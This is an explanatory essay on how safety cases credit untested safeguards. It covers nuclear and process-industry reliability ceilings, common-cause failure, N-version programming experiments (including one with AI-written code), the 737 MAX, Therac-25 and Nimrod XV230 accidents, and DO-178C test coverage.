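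Assumptions about where people will be are particularly easy to get wrong. An analyst can reduce the calculated risk of death by assuming that the area around the vessel is usually empty. ONR's draft says that formal control measures should reflect such assumptions, which here might mean restricting access. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, warn that in real catastrophes, assuming a less than 100% chance that someone is present has normally proved wrong. People come to the area to deal with a problem. In one incident at a shift change, operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers from both shifts were there working on it.

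### The nuclear ceiling of 0.3

An assumed probability of failure on demand (pfd) is much harder to confirm than an assumed heating rate, so regulators often cap the credit. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors also known as TAG-046, generally limits the claim for a computer-based system to a pfd of about 0.3. An operator claiming a lower pfd needs a robust justification, with evidence of good development and an independent examination of the finished system. Even then, ONR considers 0.0001 the lowest pfd that anyone can currently justify for a single system.

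ONR gives a practical reason for the 0.3, rather than an estimate of how often unproven software fails. Operators often want to claim a pfd of about 0.1, and ONR wanted those claims to fall clearly within its requirements for justification. The figure is also the maximum credit, so an inspector who doubts that a system would work at all need not accept it.

A limit on the credit for each system would achieve little if operators could claim credit for any number of systems. Five systems with a pfd of 0.3 each would seem to give a combined pfd of 0.0024, a 400-fold reduction in risk from systems that nobody had properly justified. ONR warns inspectors about this for "safety-related" systems, which run the plant day to day but also have some safety benefit. It is hard to tell whether these systems share a software fault. The combined credit also makes emergencies look rarer, which can lead the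 operator to put the main safety system in too low a class.

ONR therefore wants the combined failure probability claimed for such systems to be no lower than about 0.1 in any one sequence of faults. Two systems claimed at 0.3 each already give 0.09, so a third earns no further credit.

The 2026 draft principles do not seem to change this. Under the draft principle on claimed reliability, operators should consider a system's novelty, relevant operating experience and any uncertainties. Another draft principle, on programmable systems, calls for good production methods and for independent assessment that varies with the claim. Neither sets a numerical ceiling, but neither does the existing principle on computer-based systems. The 0.3 figure comes from TAG-046, which is due for its next major review in December 2026.

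The draft is stricter in *design basis analysis*, which examines whether a plant can withstand each foreseeable fault. Here the analyst should not assume that safety-related or non-safety equipment will work correctly if that would improve the outcome. If equipment not qualified for accident conditions could make the fault worse, the analyst should assume that it does. An unqualified injection system would get no credit, and if it could speed up the reaction by injecting the wrong chemical, the analyst would have to assume that it did. *Probabilistic safety analysis*, which estimates the overall risk, typically uses best estimates of reliability instead. The same control can therefore get no credit in one part of a safety case and some credit in another.

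### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical companies allocate credit with their own method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Several companies developed it independently in the 1990s, and it came into general use after a textbook appeared in 2001. An analyst takes one cause and one consequence, such as a failed cooling pump and a burst vessel, and estimates how often the cause occurs. The analyst then multiplies this frequency by the pfd of each *independent protection layer*, a control that can prevent the accident without relying on the others. The company compares the result, which should be right to within a factor of about ten, with the risk it will tolerate.

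Bridges and colleagues, two of whom helped to originate the method, think the arithmetic is too simple to need special software. They think the problem is the inputs, because many analysts take a pfd from a published list without validating that their own control achieves it. Under LOPA's rules, a control receives no credit unless staff maintain it well enough to achieve the claimed pfd, and the plant's own records can show that a published figure doesn't apply. The published figure for relief valves is irrelevant, for example, if staff find certain valves damaged every time they remove them for inspection.

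Relief valves also show how evidence can change a ceiling. Studies at several companies found a pfd between 0.001 and 0.02 for the valve itself. But many relief valves have a block valve on either side, which staff close during maintenance and sometimes forget to reopen. The studies found a block valve wrongly closed about 1% to 4% of the time, even when it was tagged as open. The committee writing a later LOPA textbook therefore set the pfd of the whole arrangement at 0.1. A site can claim a lower pfd if an independent audit shows that its block valves are wrongly closed less than 0.5% of the time, or if it installs equipment that prevents the mistake.

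For automated controls, many companies follow IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in the process industries. According to the consultancy Kenexis, analysts using the standard may credit an ordinary control system, the one that keeps the plant running, with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10. They may take no more than two such credits in one scenario, and each must be independent.

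An alarm is a control only if somebody responds to it. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British report, divides an alarm into a sensor, a device that alerts the operator, the operator, and the equipment that makes the plant safe. A company may not claim a combined probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 0.1 unless it builds and assesses the whole arrangement to IEC 61511. If any of the four parts is missing or shared with another control, the simplest course is to claim no credit for the alarm. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives 0.1 as the typical chance that an operator fails to act correctly, and 0.01 as the lowest that exceptional care may achieve.

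| Control | Most credit normally allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-based system in a nuclear plant | pfd of about 0.3 without a robust justification | ONR |
| Several safety-related computer systems together | Combined pfd of about 0.1 | ONR |
| Ordinary process control system | Risk reduction of 10, at most twice per scenario | Kenexis |
| Alarm with operator response | pfd of 0.1 unless built to IEC 61511 | *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* |
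| Relief valve with block valves | pfd of 0.1 until the site proves better | Bridges and colleagues |

The process industry allows more credit than the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Two credits for ordinary control systems give a combined probability of failure on demand of 0.01, ten times lower than the lowest figure ONR would accept for a group of safety-related systems. But according to Bridges and colleagues, two control loops can each earn credit only if they have separate sensors, processors and valves, and share little more than the rack that holds their circuit boards.

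HSE's figure of 0.01 for an excellent operator also leaves out equipment failures, so the alarm and operator together deserve less credit than 0.01 would give them. In example calculations, *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* puts the pfd of the alarm hardware at 0.045 for an ordinary control system and 0.024 for safety-rated equipment. With the safety-rated equipment and an operator who fails once in a hundred times, the combined pfd is about 0.034.

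### How an assumed number changes the result

Suppose the vessel overheats 0.1 times a year, as before, and the operator has demonstrated a pfd of 0.001 for the shutdown. With the shutdown alone, the vessel would then burst 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 times a year. The table shows the effect of adding the untested injection system.

| Credit for the injection system | Bursts per year | Average time between bursts |
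|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| pfd of 0.3 | 0.00003 | 33,000 years |
| Assumed pfd of 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 years |

The plant and the evidence are the same in every row. Suppose somebody lives next to the plant and any burst would kill them. Under the British framework that ONR uses, a risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year is the most that a member of the public should have to tolerate, and 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable". Assuming a pfd of 0.01 would lower this neighbour's estimated risk from the first figure to the second, even though nobody had switched the injection system on.

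### When controls fail together

The calculation also assumes that the two controls fail independently. What matters is how often the injection system fails *on the occasions when the shutdown has already failed*:

P(both fail) = P(shutdown fails) × P(injection fails | shutdown fails)

Suppose the injection system has a pfd of 0.01 in ordinary tests, but one in ten of the shutdown's failures has a cause that also disables the injection system. The injection system then fails in about 11% of the cases where the plant needs it, so the vessel bursts about 0.000011 times a year, eleven times as often as in the last row of the table.

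Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The cause might be a power cut, a fire, a technician who miscalibrates both sensors, or an assumption behind both designs. If the engineers designed both controls for a vessel that heats by 2°C a second, the new catalyst could defeat both, even if they came from different manufacturers and shared no parts.

Duplicating equipment protects against independent failures but does little against errors in design, software or maintenance. ONR's draft therefore treats claims of high reliability as credible only if the operator has taken measures such as using different technologies and separating the equipment. For the most important nuclear safety functions, TAG-046 tells inspectors that at least one of the diverse systems should work without a computer.

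Analysts can hide a common cause of failure by how they describe the equipment. A member of Bridges's team has seen organisations count a shutdown with two sensors, two valves and one shared computer as two separate shutdowns in their analysis. Multiplying the two probabilities of failure on demand gives a very low figure, but one computer fault would disable both shutdowns.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

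In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. In this method, called *N-version programming*, a system would run all the versions and take the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, a few ordinary programs could make one very reliable system. Supporters argued that each version would need less testing, and one suggestion was to buy the software by mail order from hobbyists.

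John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later criticised safety cases, tested the assumption of independence in 1984 and published a full account in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment.

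Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with a heavily tested reference program's. Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, about 127 shared failures would have been expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

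The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Several forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180°. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several mistakes that others also made. About half of all the faults occurred in more than one program.

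Knight and Leveson studied one small program and concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method, and some of his former students objected that the experiment had used a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. About five years after first presenting the experiment, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed far less often than those for which the critics had published failure rates. On average, their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of the critics' own studies. The critics had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had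 also not tested whether failures were independent.

The strongest reply to the critics came from a NASA group that included one of them. The group analysed 20 programs that teams had written by a method much closer to the one the critics recommended, and it also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

The reply also reports that groups of three versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs, roughly one-eighteenth of the rate for single versions. The original failure counts imply that the rate would have been about 0.0001% if the versions had failed independently. Voting therefore helped a good deal, but an analyst who credited it by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

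Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million trials, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The same geometric mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from different companies' AI systems, although none of the programs from OpenAI's system failed in these trials. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of the benefit came from outvoting one program that had failed over 10,000 times. Voting could not correct the geometric mistake when two programs in a group made it.

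These results apply most directly to programs written from the same specification. A computerised shutdown and a mechanical relief valve have much less in common, so it is more reasonable to expect them to fail independently, but their independence would be very hard to prove. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Independence therefore belongs in the operator's record of assumptions, with a basis and an owner like any other assumption.

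### No credit or partial credit

One argument for giving an untested control no credit is that any number would be a guess. The control may have a simple fault, such as a reversed wire, that would make it fail every time. To claim a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, the operator has to be at least 99% sure there is no such fault, which is hard to justify from drawings alone. Another argument is that credit weakens the incentive to test, because the operator already has the credit and a test could only take it away.

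Too much caution also has drawbacks. Bridges and colleagues say that the industry tends to overestimate risk and buy safety systems it doesn't need. Extra automatic shutdowns sometimes stop a plant unnecessarily, and restarting it can itself cause accidents. They base this on their experience as consultants and give no figures for how common it is, but the mechanism is plausible. Cautious assumptions can also add up, and in its draft, ONR tells operators to consider whether their combined effect is still appropriate. Giving no credit at all also treats a carefully reviewed injection system as if it had never been installed.

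A modest credit, such as a pfd of 0.3, answers much of this objection at little risk. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 25% chance that the injection system doesn't work at all, and that otherwise it would fail 5% of the time. Its pfd is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 0.29. An assessor can therefore have serious doubts about a control and still accept 0.3, provided there is some reason to think it won't fail from the same causes as the shutdown.

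The choice between no credit and 0.3 should rarely decide whether a plant is safe enough, because it changes the result by a factor of about three and LOPA is only accurate to within a factor of about ten. The operator can first calculate the risk without the injection system. If the result is acceptable, nobody needs to agree on the system's pfd. If the plant is acceptable only with a pfd of 0.3, the assessor has good reason to ask for a test by a fixed date and for limits on operation until then.

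If the plant is acceptable only with a pfd of 0.01, the operator should test the injection system before relying on it. One successful trial, perhaps with water in place of the inhibitor, would rule out a fault that makes the system fail every time. On the assessor's figures, that alone would reduce the pfd from 0.29 to 0.05, which is still above the required 0.01.

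## Accidents in which an untested safeguard was counted as working

Engineers have given real safeguards far more credit than the imaginary injection system received, on evidence that was little better. Three of the best-documented cases are the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, the Therac-25 cancer treatment machine and the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230. In each case, a formal safety analysis had accepted the risk before anyone died.

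### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to bring the nose back down. MCAS acted when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough, so a single faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down even when the angle was safe.

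The pilots were the safeguard against this. They could counter MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but it would act again five seconds later if the sensor still read high. To stop it for good, they had to follow the procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", which included cutting off the electric motor that moved the tail.

Boeing counted the pilots' response as a safeguard when it rated the severity of unwanted MCAS activation. American aircraft makers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much they must do to prevent it. Boeing chose "major", meaning that the failure might make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's workload, because it assumed that pilots would promptly recognise and correct the problem. If Boeing had assumed that they might not, it would have struggled to avoid a rating of "catastrophic", and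 the rule against catastrophic single failures would have applied. The assumption about pilots therefore also reduced what Boeing had to show about its sensors.

Some support for this assumption came from the FAA's guide to flight testing, which said that pilots could be assumed to take "immediate action" to relieve unusual forces on the controls. Boeing used this and similar assumptions for flight controls on all its models.

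Boeing also ran trials in a flight simulator. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had simply made the simulated tail move as MCAS would. The pilots saw a wheel turning beside them, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. When Boeing revised MCAS in 2016 to work at lower speeds, pilots assessed it in a simulator again, and the rating stayed the same.

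Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the stabilizer movement, whatever had caused it. It therefore never simulated a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. Besides setting off MCAS, a false high reading from that sensor makes the control column shake, to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the captain's and first officer's instruments disagree about speed and altitude. Boeing's trials left out the sensor, as did the technician's trial of the chemical plant's shutdown.

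In October 2018, one of the two angle-of-attack sensors on a Lion Air 737 MAX was reading about 20° higher than the other. The crew countered several automatic nose-down commands before the captain cut off the stabilizer trim motor. The captain then switched it back on, found that the problem returned almost at once, and cut it off again. The aircraft landed safely. On its next flight, a different crew faced more than 20 such commands in six minutes and did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

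That November, the FAA revised the flight manual to describe the symptoms and instruct pilots to leave the motor off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. Based on flight recorder data, the crew appears to have cut off the motor, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the control column. The motor appears to have been back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

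Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down commands as a runaway stabilizer. According to the NTSB, the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions on any of the three flights. All three crews had several other alerts to deal with, and none began the runaway stabilizer procedure at the first command. The first Lion Air crew still landed safely, so a trial consisting of only that flight would have been a pass.

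The NTSB recommended that when Boeing and other manufacturers rely on pilots to correct a failure, the FAA require them to consider every alert that might accompany it. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots will respond. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found no method for evaluating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which called for safety assessments to consider realistic pilot response times. Boeing also changed MCAS to compare both sensors, which probably matters more because pilots will need to counteract MCAS less often.

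### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. It made X-rays by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

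An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent dangerous configurations. AECL did not duplicate all of these protections in the Therac-25 and relied more on software for safety.

In 1983, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The analysis gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, and four in a billion that it would select the wrong mode. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

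If these are probabilities per treatment, the eleven machines in use, each treating 50 patients a day, would together have selected the wrong mode about once in 1,200 years and the wrong energy about once in 500,000 years. AECL could not have done enough testing to support such figures.

The figures also left out software errors, the most important cause of failure. AECL stated that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained from its analysis. The analysis considered only faulty computer parts and random disturbances, such as electrical noise. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a university course page, points out that the analysis omitted the software even though nearly all the responsibility for safety rested on it. In practice, this treated the software as if it had no errors, because an error that is not in the fault tree adds nothing to the calculated risk.

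AECL had some evidence that the software worked. Its quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested it for 2,700 hours. When the users asked about this, the manager explained that it meant 2,700 hours of use. Those hours would be useful evidence if they had included the conditions in which the software failed, but one of its errors appeared only when an operator typed quickly.

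In March 1986, an operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake, then moved the cursor back and changed the entry to electrons. The operator had used the machine many times and made the correction within about eight seconds, too quickly for the software to register it properly. The screen showed the correct treatment, but the patient received an overdose. Engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, examined the machine but could not reproduce the fault. After a second patient received an overdose in April, the hospital's physicist and the operator found that the fault depended on typing speed, and they could then reproduce the error message from the accidents at will. A tester who entered each treatment slowly could have tested the machine for years without seeing the fault.

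The Therac-20 turned out to have the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use it entered unusual combinations of settings, which sometimes blew its fuses. Nobody was hurt, because the protective circuits stopped the beam. Since the Therac-25 had the same error but lacked these circuits, the comparison suggests that the hardware AECL left out would have prevented at least the overdoses caused by this error.

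AECL had also overestimated the effect of a repair. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. They redesigned that part of the system and said the change had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed. The last, in January 1987, involved a different programming error from the one found in Tyler, so correcting the Tyler error would not have prevented it. AECL eventually made many changes to the software and added an independent hardware circuit that could shut off the beam.

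### Nimrod XV230

RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 just after refuelling in the air. It then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped into a compartment beside one of its tanks and touched a pipe carrying air from the engines at up to 400 degrees.

The main safeguard was keeping fuel away from the pipe, which depended on sound couplings and seals and on refuelling without an overflow. If fuel escaped, very little could prevent a disaster. Haddon-Cave (2013) explained in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil industry, that the crew could not reach the fire and that the compartment had no automatic fire extinguishing system. Two alarms went off within 90 seconds of refuelling, and the crew carried out their emergency drills,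 but the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the inquiry into the wider causes of the aircraft's loss and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he calls the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two parts of the safety case between 2001 and 2004, and a Ministry of Defence project team completed it in 2005. QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

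BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the danger of a fire from the hot pipe, was left both open and unclassified. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader, George Baber, later said the team had graded an explosion there as "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

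The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record can be good evidence, but the aircraft had changed during that time. BAE Systems' predecessors had fitted the original pipe in about 1969, a further hot-air system in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought an overflow during air-to-air refuelling was the most likely source of the fuel. The refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old when the safety case was written, and the RAF had been flying the aircraft much more intensively since the late 1990s.

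There had also been warnings. According to FlightGlobal, flight tests of another version of the Nimrod in the mid-1980s had identified the danger of fuel meeting a hot pipe, but the RAF did nothing about it on XV230's type. A hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, adds that nobody was monitoring trends in fuel leaks or analysing past duct failures. The missing test was therefore mostly an examination of records and of the compartment itself. Engineers who asked what would happen if fuel leaked there would have found that nothing could put out the fire.

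An audit might have revealed some of this, but the ministry had stopped full airworthiness audits during years of budget cuts. Auditors of military safety cases mostly checked process. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, pointed out that a former railway inspector had made the same complaint to an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. The inspector said that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

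Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted nearly all of them. The ministry set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The new name did not last, and the authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* uses "safety case". The manual says that safety cases are too often a store of evidence with no argument connecting it to the claim.

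### What the accidents have in common

A limit on numerical credit, such as the nuclear regulator's probability of failure on demand of 0.3, would have caught only AECL's assumption, which was in the analysis as a number that a reviewer could have challenged. Boeing's assumption was part of a severity rating, and the Nimrod team's was in the words "Tolerable" and "improbable". To find untested assumptions, an assessor has to look at the ratings as well as the calculations and ask what each one would be if the safeguard failed.

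In all three cases, little else would also have prevented an accident if the safeguard failed. AECL had removed interlocks, Boeing let MCAS act on one sensor, and the Nimrod's compartment had no fire suppression. Some of these gaps existed because the safeguard had been counted as working. A company that believes a safeguard will work has less reason to pay for another, which makes a fatal accident more likely if the first one fails.

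The assessors had evidence, but it supported a narrower claim than the one they accepted, and it did not establish that the safeguard would work in the conditions of the accident. Boeing's trials showed that pilots could handle unintended stabilizer movement when little else was happening. AECL's record of use showed that the software had worked for its users so far, and the Nimrod's long service showed that a fire of this kind was infrequent.

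Some of the missing checks would not have been difficult. Boeing already had the simulator and the pilots, and could have fed in a false sensor reading. QinetiQ could have read the reports. The Therac-25's error would have been harder to find, because a tester would have had to think of typing speed as a hazard. Even so, a test with experienced operators might have found it by chance.

The cases differ in how much blame the engineers deserve. Boeing's assumptions were consistent with official guidance, and the NTSB directed its recommendations at the FAA. Haddon-Cave accused named individuals of serious failings and concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. This is plausible, since the existing safety case already listed the fatal hazard, but someone would still have had to pay to repair an old aircraft that the RAF was about to replace.

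### What accidents chosen afterwards cannot show

These cases are well known because the safeguards failed. An untested safeguard that works when needed rarely leads to an inquiry, so the cases do not show that untested safeguards usually fail.

Suppose two industries each have 1,000 untested safeguards, of which 1% are defective in the first industry and 30% in the second. If one in ten defective safeguards eventually causes an accident, the first industry will have one accident and the second will have 30. An inquiry into any of these accidents would find that a company had relied on an untested safeguard, and its report would read much the same in either industry. Somebody would have to count the safeguards that worked to tell the industries apart.

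The 737 MAX provides some of this missing information. Boeing made the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, most of which have no comparable record of crashes. Perhaps the assumptions were reasonable for simpler failures, or perhaps pilots on the other models seldom had to respond to a failure like the one on the MAX. The NTSB was concerned that other aircraft might have the same weakness, but it did not try to estimate how many did.

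These accidents do not show how much safer a tested control would have been. Measuring that would require comparing tested and untested controls that faced similar emergencies. Tested controls fail too, and software with a good record can fail in a new setting, as it did on the Ariane 5 rocket.

Famous accidents may not be typical. Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved programming errors. Most computer-related accidents came from mistakes in the requirements, such as omitting a situation the software needed to handle. An engineer who learned only from the Therac-25 might spend too much time looking for coding errors and too little checking whether the requirements were right.

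The accounts also have gaps. Nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, and Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that only partial information exists about how AECL developed the software. Most of XV230's wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it. The NTSB wrote its recommendations while the inquiries into both 737 MAX crashes were still under way. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the missing test look more obvious than it was to engineers choosing among hundreds of possible tests.

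The Nimrod accident is also poor evidence about safety cases in general. Sujan et al. (2016) describe criticism that bad safety case practices contributed to accidents, but we cannot tell from one very bad safety case whether good ones help.

A better way to find out how often untested assumptions are true is to check many of them before anything goes wrong. The studies of relief valves did this for the assumption that staff reopen the block valves. Manufacturers could test assumptions about pilots the same way, by putting many ordinary crews in a simulator, presenting a realistic failure with all its alerts, and counting how many respond in time.

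## Whether careful development counts as proof

Regulators of airliners and nuclear plants expect suppliers to document in detail how they develop safety-critical software. These records are called *process evidence*. For the chemical plant's shutdown program, they might include the minutes of a design review and a log of every code change. *Product evidence*, such as a test in which the program closed the valve, concerns the finished software.

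An assessor who accepts evidence of a careful development process is relying on a general belief that careful teams leave fewer faults. The assessor still has to decide how much weight that belief deserves for a particular program, since a careful team can leave a fault in and a short program can be correct even if the team was careless.

### What DO-178C requires

Much of the evidence under DO-178C, the aviation software guideline, is process evidence. Developers start from a software level, which reflects the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. The level determines which *objectives* they must meet and how much of the code their tests must cover. Rushby (2017) gives the number of objectives at each level. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) explains the coverage requirements, which have stayed the same since the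 previous version of the guideline.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statement, decision and modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway judged that 21 of the 71 objectives for Level A bear directly on whether the software is correct, 36 bear on how confident anyone can be that it is, and 14 supply context. The coverage objectives are in the group about confidence. A program can be correct even if the tests never ran one of its lines, but there is less reason to believe that it is.

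Developers must meet some objectives with *independence*, which means that someone other than the author checks the work. Higher levels require more independence. According to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), the only things Level A adds to Level B are more independent checking and stricter coverage, both of which concern confidence.

The developers must also maintain *traceability*, which means linking each requirement for the aircraft to a more detailed requirement for the software, and linking that to the code and tests for it. A reviewer can follow the links from the requirements to find any that lack tests, and from the code back to the requirements to find code that no requirement calls for.

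Programmers sometimes add requirements of their own, and they must report these to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft. In the chemical plant, a programmer might decide to ignore any high reading that lasts less than half a second, so that electrical noise doesn't stop the plant. This would delay every shutdown by half a second, and someone who knows how fast the vessel heats should decide whether that delay is safe.

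### How much of the code the tests reach

Developers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests ran. *Statement coverage* requires every instruction to run at least once. *Decision coverage* also requires every decision in the code to be true at least once and false at least once. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

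Suppose the shutdown program also reads a pressure sensor, and should close the feed valve if either the temperature or the pressure is too high. A test with only the temperature too high runs the instruction that closes the valve, which is enough for statement coverage. Adding a test with both readings normal achieves decision coverage, because the two tests cover both outcomes, closing the valve and leaving it open. But a program that ignored the pressure sensor would pass both tests. MC/DC requires a third test, with only the pressure too high, which that program would fail.

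| Test | Temperature | Pressure | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Normal | Close the valve |
| 2 | Normal | High | Close the valve |
| 3 | Normal | Normal | Leave it open |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the temperature, and tests 2 and 3 only in the pressure, so they show that each reading affects the result. A program that ignored the pressure would fail test 2. If the programmer had written "and" instead of "or", the program would fail tests 1 and 2.

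MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report that some aircraft code has more than 36 conditions in a single decision. With 36 independent conditions, trying every combination at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years, but MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

Testing so few combinations lets some faults through. Suppose the programmer mistakenly told the program to close the valve when *exactly one* reading is high. The program would pass all three tests in the table, but would leave the valve open when the temperature and pressure were both too high, probably the worst emergency. A sensible tester would try that combination, but full MC/DC doesn't require it.

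Coverage also cannot reveal a missing requirement if the code omits it too. If nobody had written down that high pressure should close the valve, the code would have no pressure condition, and two tests would be enough for full MC/DC. Tests therefore have to come from the requirements. A tester who writes them from the code to raise the coverage figure tends to assume that whatever the code does is correct. When tests based on requirements leave some code unexecuted, someone may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or added a function that nobody wanted.

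### Why a list of techniques doesn't give a failure rate

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in many industries, defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Each corresponds to a range of probability of failure on demand (pfd), from 0.01–0.1 for SIL 1 to 0.00001–0.0001 for SIL 4. The standard's tables of software techniques recommend some techniques more strongly as the SIL rises.

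ONR grades its expectations in a similar way. For static analysis, a design review may be enough for the least critical class of nuclear system. For the middle class, the analysis may also cover how control and data flow through the program. For the most critical class, ONR also expects formal inspections and checks of boundary values and run-time errors.

Such tables contain no measurements of the program, so using the techniques for SIL 2 does not show that a program's pfd is below 0.01. Hardware often fails at random as parts break, and engineers can count those failures, but software fails when an input reaches an existing fault. Its pfd therefore depends on which faults remain and how often real emergencies trigger them. Two teams could follow the SIL 2 list equally well, yet one might leave no faults while the other leaves a fault that one emergency in ten would trigger, giving its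 program a pfd of 0.1. To find the difference, someone would have to run the programs on a large sample of realistic emergencies.

An operator needs to use suitable development techniques to claim a pfd, but can't calculate the pfd from them. For a system built with SIL 1 techniques, ONR would initially accept a pfd of 0.1, the worst end of the standard's range. It might accept 0.01 if the operator adds enough further evidence, such as a selection of SIL 2 techniques. For its most critical class, ONR expects SIL 4 techniques but still accepts no pfd below its limit of 0.0001, although the standard's range for SIL 4 goes ten times lower.

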